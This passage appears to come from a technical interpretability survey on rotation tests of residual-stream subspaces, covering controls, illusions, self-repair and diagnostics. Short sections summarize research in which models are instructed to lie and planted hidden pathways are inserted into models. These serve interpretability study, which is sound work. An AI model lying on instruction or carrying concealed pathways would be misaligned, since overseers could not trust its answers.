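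This control has the same rank as D but not the same energy. Guda rotated the strongest directions in F, 45 on average, which held 23 to 31 percent of F's energy. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, 45 random directions would hold about 1 percent. D comes from an even stronger set of directions, so rotating it probably moved the stream vector much farther than the control did. The output was more sensitive to rotating D than to rotating 12 arbitrary directions, but this may be because rotating D moved more content.

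The same problem affects the comparison between D and S. Guda describes D as closer to the prediction, but D, S and F are all at right angles to the predicted token's vector. D counts as closer only because PCA extracted it first. Guda also finds that the predicted token's vector is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at 84 to 87 degrees, so removing it beforehand probably has little effect on which directions end up in D. The delay between D and S may therefore reflect a decrease in variance. Guda acknowledges that no experiment repeated the split with a random vector or another token's vector in place of the predicted token's, which would directly test whether the prediction matters.

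The results of rotating the strongest directions in F suggest a gradual decrease rather than a sharp boundary. The output first changed at token 6.52 on average, which Guda couldn't distinguish statistically from the result for S. When Guda instead rotated the directions along which F changes from one generated token to the next, the text collapsed into fragments in 92.3 percent of cases, and in six of the models every output failed. The number of rotated directions alone doesn't explain this, because Mistral 7B also failed in most cases with only ten directions rotated. The experiment had no control matched for energy, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from the role of these directions and how much from the size of the change.

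In all these experiments, Guda measured the output of the whole network. Every component after the rotated layer received the altered stream, and so did the final step that scores the next token. The results show that something after that layer depends on D, but they can't show whether an attention head reads it, whether an MLP layer does, or how many components are involved. Guda notes this in the paper's limitations.

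### A single disturbance early in the network

Guda also disturbed each subspace once, about an eighth of the way through the network, and measured the KL divergence between the normal and altered next-token probabilities. These prompts asked for one-word answers, and D usually had only about four dimensions and S about ten. The averages over the ten models, in nats, were:

| Subspace | Direction changed | Length halved |
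|---|---|---|
| P | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| S | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| F | 2.846 | 0.047 |

For P, D and S, the change of direction was a random rotation. The result for P is exactly zero because a one-dimensional subspace has nothing to rotate. For F, the change was a random permutation of coordinates combined with random sign flips. Like a rotation, this preserves the vector's length, but its angle can't be set to, say, 10 or 20 degrees, so it can't produce a curve of effect against angle.

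F has the largest effect partly because it contains almost the entire stream. Guda notes that the hierarchy is based on total effects, not effects per dimension. Rotating the roughly four dimensions of D changed the output about as much as halving thousands of dimensions in F.

In every subspace in the table where a rotation is possible, rotating the vector has a larger effect than halving it, but rotating also moves the vector further. A random rotation typically moves a vector by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so rotation should have about eight times the effect of halving even if the network is equally sensitive to both kinds of change. The ratio of the two effects is 5 for D and 8 for S, which is no evidence that direction matters more than length within those subspaces.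 The ratio of 60 for F is well above eight, although the square rule may not hold for a disturbance that large.

Guda then tracked the rotated D component through later layers. The rotation initially turned it by 102 degrees on average. By the second-to-last layer, it was within 2 degrees of its normal direction in all seven dense models (those that use all their weights for every token). Later layers had either corrected it or added enough of their own to outweigh it. In two of the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, it was still off by more than 4 degrees. On a more varied set of prompts, the deviation in the largest GPT-OSS model was 30 degrees.

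These angles exclude the final layer, where the deviation can grow again. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.59 to 39.48 degrees. Guda attributes this increase to the output projection and excludes it. Even so, a small angle near the end of the network does not prove that the network has completely undone the rotation.

The recovery helps explain why a single early rotation had a small effect while repeated late rotations changed most outputs. Guda's two experiments also differed in their prompts, their measures and the size of D, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. In a rotation test, it is safest to record a head's score in the layer where the rotation happens, before later layers can alter the rotation's effect.

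### Direction and length at equal distance

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, removed the difference in distance that complicates Guda's comparison. They either turned a stream vector toward a random perpendicular direction or made it longer or shorter, and chose the angle so that both changes moved the vector equally far. For a distance $\delta$ and a vector $h$, the angle is

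$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h \rVert^2}\right).$$

A vector of length 20 would turn by about 3 degrees for a distance of 1 and about 14 degrees for a distance of 5.

Vardhan and Teja turned vectors or changed their length at every token in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model with a 1,024-dimensional stream. Without any change, the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences averaged 4.107. At a distance of 1, turning the vectors raised the loss by 0.368 and changing their length raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and 1.4 at a distance of 20, as both changes came close to destroying the model's predictions.

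Part of this gap follows from the architecture. Pythia normalizes the stream before each component reads it, which cancels almost any change in length. Making the vector longer or shorter mostly affects how much later additions count relative to what is already there. A small turn in a random direction is almost the same as adding random noise, which normalization doesn't remove. The turned and rescaled vectors are also equally far from their normal values only at the point where the changes are applied. By the last layer, vectors turned by a distance of 5 were 3.18 times as far from their normal values as vectors rescaled by the same distance.

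The ranking reversed on a grammar test, in which the model should give "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs." Accuracy started at 89.5 percent. At a distance of 5, changing the vector's length lowered it by 20.4 percentage points, while turning the vector lowered it by 1.6. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles. Alternatively, the two measures may respond differently to the same damage. The grammar test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that lowers the probability of both equally doesn't affect accuracy, though it counts fully toward the loss.

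In a follow-up experiment, they restored the model's original attention patterns but kept the turned vectors. This recovered 28.4 percent of the damage to the loss, compared with 15.2 percent when they had changed the vectors' lengths instead. The result suggests that a substantial part of the damage from turning a vector comes from heads attending to the wrong tokens. However, the experiment doesn't identify those heads, and they didn't confine the turns to any subspace.

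The main pattern also appeared in a larger Pythia model, but Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Guda cites their result to support the view that direction matters more than length, but that support is weaker than it appears because all ten of Guda's models use RMSNorm.

### Autoencoders moved between training runs

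Sometimes a rotation occurs without an experimenter applying it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared language models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's residual stream and applied it to another's, using the same text for both.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes the dot product of the activation with one fixed vector per feature, so these vectors are read vectors in the sense used here. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse than that.

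The first test used a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional stream, trained on strings of brackets. The autoencoder's score on a different training run was negative at every site inside the network. McCann then fitted one rotation that brought the second model's activations as close as possible to the first model's (an orthogonal Procrustes fit) and applied the autoencoder again. The score rose to between 0.976 and 0.990, within 0.025 of the score on the autoencoder's own model. The second test used nine training runs of Pythia-70m, which has a 512-dimensional stream. Before rotation, the average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative from the middle layers onward. After rotation, they rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 and were lowest at the input to the first layer.

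This resembles a rotation test because the encoder's read vectors stayed fixed while the activations changed orientation. Rotating the activations back restored the encoder's performance, much as the compensating rotation of a head's weights restores the head's. The grokking networks that Mehendale and Chopra studied showed the same effect with an output layer instead of an autoencoder. Unlike in a deliberate test, however, the rotation covered the whole space, so it can't show which subspace the encoder depends on. The autoencoder, like a probe, also isn't part of the network.

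The bracket models also provide something like a control. In one group of runs, McCann had frozen the same input and output weights in every model, which gave some directions a fixed meaning. A vector that shifted the model's estimate of nesting depth lay along such a direction, and it worked as well in the other runs as in the run it came from. A vector for closing brackets lay mostly in directions that could differ between runs. At a low strength, it had no effect in the model it came from but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the others. The rotation therefore disrupted the directions that could differ between runs but not those fixed by the shared weights.

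The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. As a baseline for the small model, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations, and the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98. It can evidently reconstruct almost any data with that average and covariance, whether or not the data contains the right features.

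A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. In the bracket models, it rose to between 0.27 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 when the model was the same. One rotation explains a large part of the difference between training runs, but many features still don't match.

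McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Two measurements support this: the distance of each rotation from the identity matrix, and the distribution of its eigenvalues, which for a rotation correspond to a set of angles. But a nonrandom matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place would pass both checks. McCann also shows that the fitted rotations are not close to permutations, but the shift matrix, written in different coordinates, would pass that check too. The rotations are clearly large, but the claim that they are uniformly random is much stronger, and McCann's post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, identifies it as the claim most in need of scrutiny.

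Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model, nearly all decoder directions at intermediate layers had a close counterpart in the other model's autoencoder, with an average cosine above 0.9. If the two models differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains the match by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but an autoencoder's encoder and decoder both work in the same activation space. The autoencoders may instead have matched because they started from the same initial weights and moved little during training. The high cosines can't show that the two models share features if neither model's autoencoder works on the other.

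Activations can also change orientation during a single training run. McCann compared an early checkpoint with the final one for one layer of one Pythia model. The autoencoder, which normally scored 0.907, scored −0.86 when applied across the two checkpoints and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the study because it rests on a single pair of checkpoints. Still, it is a practical reason to fit the subspace for a rotation test on the exact checkpoint under study.

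### Directions that turn from layer to layer

A network's own computation can also rotate a direction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge true and false statements, instructing them either to be honest or to lie. At each layer, they computed separate "factuality directions" for honest and lying prompts by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

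In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated into clusters. They became perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite in later ones. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across a set of 156 instructions to lie that they wrote, and when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They also found it in a task where the model had to judge left and right from another person's viewpoint. The pattern was not clear for questions the model reliably got wrong without being told to, because true and false statements separated less well and there was no stable direction to track.

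To look for a causal link, Yang and colleagues copied the average output of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. They ranked the heads by their effect on the answer and patched up to 30 of them together. As they added heads, the model's answers increasingly shifted toward lying and the factuality direction increasingly rotated away from its orientation in honest runs. A few heads produced most of the change in behavior. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either the answers or the direction.

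The paper's introduction describes this as evidence of a causal link between behavior and rotation, but the results section says the experiment doesn't directly establish that rotation affects behavior, and suggests a common cause instead. The patched heads could change both the answer and the geometry through separate routes.

It is also possible that nothing inside the network rotates. Suppose the activations contain one component for whether the statement is true and another, at right angles to it, for whether the model is about to answer "true." Let $t$ and $u$ be the differences in these components between true and false statements when the model is honest. The factuality direction is then $t + u$ for honest prompts and $t - u$ for lying prompts, because lying reverses the answer. The cosine between them is

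$$\frac{\lVert t \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.8 if $t$ is three times as long as $u$, 0 if they are equally long, and −0.8 if $u$ is three times as long as $t$. If $u$ grew relative to $t$ in later layers, as the model prepares its answer, the two directions would appear to rotate apart even though $t$ and $u$ each kept the same orientation. Yang and colleagues analyzed only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so the answers were reversed. Testing whether the orientation itself matters would require turning the factuality direction in an honest run by the observed angle and checking whether the model begins to lie.

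## When the result misleads

A rotation test gives a false positive when the score changes even though the component doesn't use the subspace as claimed. It gives a false negative when the component does use the subspace but the score doesn't change. Controls make false positives less likely but don't rule them out, because they can show that a subspace is special without showing why.

### The right length in the wrong place

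A rotated vector has the right length, but the network might never produce it on ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for the 150 character counts lie along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. A random rotation turns a point on this curve to a random direction, which has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being within 20 degrees of any given direction. Most rotated vectors therefore don't correspond to any character count. Even a rotated vector that landed on the curve could create an unnatural combination, where the rotated part indicates the end of a line while the complement still holds features typical of the beginning.

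Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied when such off-distribution vectors lead to wrong conclusions. They compared natural activations with activations edited by three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a subspace's content between inputs. All three methods measurably shifted the activations away from the natural ones. Some of this shift follows from geometry. For example, if the activations of one class fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disk.

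Moving an activation $h$ outside its natural distribution is harmless for many claims if the change $v$ lies in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, meaning that $Wv = 0$. The matrix's output is then unchanged, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues stress that whether the change does harm depends on the claim. The same change could invalidate a claim about what the individual weights in $W$ contribute.

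The harmful kind opens a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In their worked example, a network adds up the outputs of three ReLU units and answers "class A" if the sum is positive. The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Before its ReLU, the third unit computes

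$$x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4,$$

which is zero for both class A inputs and negative for both class B inputs, so this unit never activates. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The network answers "class A", as the researcher hoped, but it does so entirely through a unit that no class A input uses.

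An edit can also affect the network's output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class and a context value from elsewhere in the network. The edited network still answers "class A" when the context value is below 0.75, but switches to the third class when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the network would not answer with the third class at any context value below 1.

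Rotations can also activate pathways that natural inputs don't use. Suppose the natural content of a subspace is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a neuron with a ReLU has the read vector (−1, 0). The neuron outputs zero on all natural inputs, but a half turn of (1, 0) makes it output 1. Measuring a head's raw query-key product is safer because the product has no threshold, so the formula for the rotated score holds equally well for unnatural vectors. The risk is higher for attention weights and higher still for the model's final output, because each step adds nonlinearities.

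Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that train an intervention, such as distributed alignment search. During training, they penalize the distance between the edited vector and the average of natural vectors that have the values the edit should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and gave subspaces that worked better on a held-out group of classes. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it.

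The experimenter can choose rotations that end near natural content. For example, to turn the content vector for 42 characters toward the one for 60, the experimenter rotates it by the angle between them, in the plane that contains both. If random rotations change the score but rotations toward natural content don't, the head can respond to the subspace but probably doesn't on ordinary text.

### Measuring how far a vector has moved

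Many researchers check an intervention by comparing the edited activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three kinds of edit in Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For pairs of natural activations at the same token position, the middle 90 percent of cosines ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90 percent of length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The paper concludes that the edits were well within the natural range, although a cosine between 0.99 and 0.997 would fall below it. Its comparison with the next token position is more convincing, because edits there moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore can't explain the result.

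The cosine between whole vectors is a weak check for a rotation test. If a subspace holds a fraction $E$ of a vector's energy, completely reversing the content of that subspace still leaves a cosine of $1 - 2E$. For a subspace with 0.1 percent of the energy, the cosine is 0.998, which would look normal in Gemma 3.

Comparing queries is better than comparing whole stream vectors, because a head uses only the query from the attending token to compute a score. In GPT-2 small, a query has 64 dimensions and the stream has 768, so at least 704 dimensions of the stream have no effect on a given head's query. Comparing whole stream vectors would count differences in those dimensions, even though they don't matter for a claim about that head's score.

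Even a well-designed distance measure can't show that an intervention worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen switched them off to determine which successful interventions depended on them. They then scored each method of detecting those interventions by its AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to the natural activations than the other successful ones.

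Liu and Chen's own method tests for unusual activity in later layers. It records the normal range of every later MLP neuron in natural runs with the same answer, then repeats the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within that range. It measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, though in the simplest version of the benchmark, forcing neurons back into range is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination of activations was unusual.

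In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen prevented a trained search from using the directions that normally carry the answer, and about 30 percent of its successes on subject-verb agreement at the final token then relied on such neurons. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary interventions, but a search in the wrong subspace can still find one. Neither figure can include pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

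Testing an intervention in several contexts gives some protection against misleading results. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) followed Grant and colleagues' advice to do so, repeating its intervention at five depths, on three sets of prompts, and at five orientations with the length held fixed. For displacements it considered unnaturally large, it interpreted only the order of the effects, not their sizes, and the same caution applies to large random rotations.

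### Several features in one subspace

A subspace found by looking for one feature may also contain others, and the head may read one of those. Ablation has this problem too, but rotation can also turn one feature's content into another's.

Suppose the first axis of a two-dimensional subspace encodes the character count and the second encodes whether the text is in a table. The head reads only the second axis, so its read vector within the subspace is (0, 1.5). None of the test prompts contain a table, so the second coordinate is always zero. A token with content (2, 0) contributes nothing to the score, but rotating it by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), which adds 3. The experimenter may conclude that the head reads the character count, although the head ignores it. Choosing prompts without tables doesn't prevent this mistake, because the rotation itself creates the table signal. Swapping the subspace's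 content between two of these prompts would leave the score unchanged.

The read vector gives a more direct check. For a given target token, the head responds only to the projection of the subspace's content $a$ onto $b$, the read vector's part in the subspace. One can calculate $a \cdot b$ for many natural inputs and see what it varies with. The head reads the character count if $a \cdot b$ rises and falls with the count when everything else is held constant, but it reads something else if $a \cdot b$ changes only when a table begins. The score can't determine whether "character count" is the right label for the variable, which is a separate question.

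The read vector can also contain a mixture of features. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* computes the direction in GPT-2 small that most strongly shifts the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. On a single prompt, this direction reflects the order of the names and, to some extent, which names they are. The researchers averaged it over 2,000 prompts, expecting the effects of the particular names to cancel out and the effect of their order to remain. In a rotation test, averaging $b$ over prompts that share one feature and differ in others would serve the same purpose.

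### The dormant-pathway illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes a subtler false positive. Swapping content along a single direction between two inputs, called patching, can change the output exactly as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden values and one output. The network multiplies its input $x$ by $(1, 0, 1)$ to get the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, then takes their dot product with $(0, 2, 1)$, which gives the output $x$.

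The first hidden value varies with the input but is causally disconnected, meaning that changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero on natural inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose that someone patches along a direction halfway between the first two axes,

$$v = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, 0\right).$$

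The original input is 1 and the second input is 5, so their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along $v$ to match the second input adds 2 to each of the first two coordinates. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third value, which actually carries the signal, would give the same output. Here, the patch gives that output because it uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one.

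Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the repeated name had, and that the name movers in later layers read this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but appeared to contribute little. The researchers trained a search for a direction in the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations, patched along it between prompts with opposite name orders, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared:

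| Patched part | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100 percent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's confidence. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output eliminated most of the effect. The output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 of them. The effect of patching the direction from the residual stream barely depended on its unread part.

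The search found an effective direction even when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. This suggests that such directions exist because of where the MLP sits in the network, not because of anything it has learned. Widening the subspace to 100 dimensions didn't remove the illusion. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream, where all earlier results for a token have to pass, and checking more than the effect on the final output.

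### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information. Natural activations usually vary in directions that the next weight matrix ignores, so a useful direction can also have a disconnected part.

To show that the test for the illusion is unreliable, they apply it to the third hidden value in the small network, which is clearly the correct direction. This direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 20 percent of the effect remains. The test would therefore count the correct direction as an illusion.

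The 20 percent figure depends on leaving the connected part at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the patch give an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it makes the illusion smaller. Their broader criticism still holds. After rescaling, the halfway direction keeps its full effect, as the correct direction does, and without rescaling it keeps 40 percent, which is more than the correct direction keeps. The test can't distinguish the two directions because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so it doesn't have this problem.

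Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the preference measure can halve without changing behavior, for instance if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in GPT-2, the correct name starts out roughly 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7 percent drop in the preference measure leaves it only 6 or 7 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this effect is substantial for one component, since several components normally share the task and three effects of that size would reverse the answer.

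The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger because the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts. It could therefore find a direction that changes that one answer and nothing else. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a component's real role. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in rotated coordinates, the halfway direction in the small network looks like the correct one. They also consider whether GPT-2's MLP contains two signals that normally cancel out, so that patching one exposes the other. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in many MLP layers, and because random weights give the same result. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, so the two sides overlap. The strongest evidence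 against the claim that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names is that replacing its entire activation doesn't weaken the model's answer.

### Rotations have the same weakness

A within-subspace rotation can also activate a dormant direction. In the small network with an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Suppose the experimenter rotates the first two, one disconnected and the other dormant. In the notation used earlier, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 2)$ and $c = 1$, so a rotation by an angle $\theta$ changes the output to

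$$s' = 1 + 2\sin\theta.$$

Rotating the unused plane raises the output to 3 at 90 degrees and lowers it to −1 at −90 degrees, with a spread of 1.41 over random rotations. Rotating the first and third values, one of which carries the signal, gives a spread of only 1, so the unused plane looks more important than the used one. Controls with matched energy wouldn't correct this, because the unused plane already holds less energy.

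The spread correctly shows that the network is sensitive to the unused plane. But that plane's contribution, $a \cdot b$, is zero for every input, while the other plane's contribution equals the input.

For a given target token, an attention score always depends on only one direction in the subspace, the one along $b$. A random rotation moves content from the other dimensions onto $b$. In a 64-dimensional subspace, nearly all of the content that produces the spread may therefore come from dimensions that normally have no effect on the score.

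One advantage of the rotation test over a trained patch is that its random rotations aren't optimized to produce a particular answer, so they don't search for a dormant pathway. This advantage disappears if the subspace came from a trained search. Liu and Chen trained searches on models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 percent of the successes got most of their effect from those pathways.

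An experimenter can check for dormant directions in two simple ways. One is to measure how much $a \cdot b$ varies over natural inputs, which requires no intervention. The other is to swap the entire content of the subspace between inputs. Replacing (1, 0) with (5, 0) in the unused plane leaves the output at 1, while replacing (1, 1) with (5, 5) in the plane that includes the signal changes the output to 5. The swap has to cover the whole subspace because patching along a single slanted direction causes the illusion.

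### When the score doesn't move

A component may depend only on the length of a subspace's content. Suppose it computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and the experimenter rotates its input by 90 degrees:

```
before:  (3, 4)     9 + 16 = 25
after:   (-4, 3)    16 + 9 = 25
```

A rotation test can miss a component that depends only on the length of the content in the subspace. For example, if a component computes the sum of the content's squared coordinates and the result is 25, any rotation around the origin leaves it at 25, but removing the content lowers it to 0 and doubling the content raises it to 100. Gated MLP neurons could compute such a sum, because they multiply two linear functions of the same input. A query-key product can't depend only on length when the experimenter rotates one of its inputs, because it is linear in that input. Rotating around an average other than zero can also reveal a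 dependence on length, because it changes the length of the content.

Rotation can't test a rank-one subspace at all, so the experimenter has to flip the sign instead. For a contribution of 3 and a complement's contribution of 1, the scores are:

```
rotation:    2 stays 2      1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4
sign flip:   2 becomes -2   1 - 2 × 1.5 = -2
```

A sign flip around zero can easily produce an unnatural value. If a feature takes only the values 1 and 5, flipping 5 around zero gives −5, but flipping it around their average, 3, gives 1. When a feature has two equally common values, a flip around the average swaps each value for the other. The position signal in GPT-2's residual stream would suit this test, since it mainly distinguishes two orders of names. The right controls are flips of other single directions, because a flip has no angle to vary and involves no random draws that would give a spread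 of results.

A head's attention weights, as mentioned earlier, don't respond to an equal change in every token's score. Suppose the query can attend to two tokens, and a rotation lowers both scores by 2:

```
before:  scores 3 and 1     weights 0.88 and 0.12
after:   scores 1 and -1    weights 0.88 and 0.12
```

The shift multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels out:

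$$\frac{e^{s_B - 2}}{\sum_C e^{s_C - 2}} = \frac{e^{s_B}}{\sum_C e^{s_C}}.$$

Equal shifts occur when all the keys have a large part in common. The read vectors $b_C$ for the different tokens then share that part, and turning the query's content toward or away from it changes all the scores together. If a small rotation changes $a$ by $\Delta a$, the logarithm of token B's attention weight changes by approximately

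$$\Delta a \cdot \left(b_B - \sum_C a_{AC}\, b_C\right),$$

where $a_{AC}$ is the weight that token A gives to token C. Only the difference between B's read vector and the weighted average matters. For a claim that the head's queries read from the subspace, unchanged weights can be a false negative. If the claim is about where the head attends, the drop in the raw score is a false positive instead.

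Later parts of the network can also hide an effect. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the correct answer, which needs a total above 2 to win:

```
before:  3 + 3 = 6    correct answer
after:   0 + 3 = 3    correct answer
```

The rotation stopped the first head from helping, but the second head was enough on its own. Measuring the first head's own score would have shown the change. Some networks also compensate actively, which is called self-repair. GPT-2 small has backup heads that act somewhat like its name movers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites research showing that normally inactive backup components in large language models can switch on when an experimenter removes another component. In Guda's experiments, later layers largely undid a single early rotation.

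Wu and colleagues found a related problem when they looked for the name-order signal in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in the combined output of layer 8's attention heads produced the expected answer about 48 percent of the time, but patching one direction in any single head's output never did. The heads seem to share the signal, so changing one isn't enough to flip the answer. Someone who tested each head separately and checked only the answer would have concluded that none of them mattered.

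*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examined how language models recover from corrupted inputs. In a small model, removing four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal, averaged over the layers tested. Removal could have done more damage in one layer without changing the average much. But the effects associated with successful repair built up gradually in the residual stream, which is consistent with no single layer being responsible.

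If a rotation changes a head's score but not the model's output, the experimenter can apply it to several heads at once. In the example with two heads, neither rotation alone changes the answer, but both together reduce the total to 0. The experimenter can also hold the outputs of later components at their values from the normal run, which prevents those components from compensating. If the output then changes, later components were masking the effect.

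### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotations change the score, but rotations toward natural content don't | Off-distribution vectors | Compare the rotated queries with natural queries |
| The spread is large, but the contribution is zero on every input | Dormant direction in the subspace | Swap the subspace's entire content between inputs |
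| The natural contribution varies with a different feature from the one in the claim | Several features in one subspace | Vary one feature at a time and recalculate $a \cdot b$ |
| The output changes as expected, but later neurons leave their normal range | Hidden pathway | Force those neurons back into range and repeat the rotation |
| The effect is no larger than that of an energy-matched control | The rotation moved a lot of content | Divide each spread by the length rotated |
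| Removing the content has an effect, but rotating it doesn't | Component reads only length | Double the content without turning it |
| The score is identical at every angle | Rank-one subspace, or a rotation that never reached the component | Flip the sign around the average and run a positive control |
| The raw scores change, but the attention weights don't | Equal shift in every token's score | Subtract the average score of the other tokens |
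| The head's score changes, but the model's output doesn't | Redundancy or self-repair | Rotate the input to several heads, or hold later components fixed |

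## From dependence on a subspace to a claim about computation

Suppose a language model represents the day of the week in a plane of its residual stream. An experimenter rotates one attention head's query-side input within that plane, and the head's score changes far more than under any control rotation. It is tempting to conclude that the head computes with the weekday, but that conclusion needs five premises:

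1. The score changed because this head reads this plane, not because of the size of the disturbance or an error in the code.
2. The plane's content affects the score on ordinary text, not only after a rotation.
3. The content that the head reads is the weekday, not something that usually goes with it, such as whether the text is about work.
4. Replacing one weekday with another changes the score as a real change of weekday would.
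5. The model's answer depends on the score, and does so in prompts other than the ones tested.

A random rotation with good controls supports the premise that the head reads the plane, but it doesn't test the other four premises. To check whether the plane matters on ordinary text, the experimenter has to measure the contribution $a \cdot b$ on natural inputs. To distinguish the weekday from the things that usually occur with it, the experimenter needs inputs where they don't occur together, such as a text about working on a Sunday. A random rotation also doesn't set the weekday to a value chosen in advance, so there is no correct score to compare the new one with. Finally, a change in one head's score may not affect the model's answer.

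### Swapping content in better coordinates

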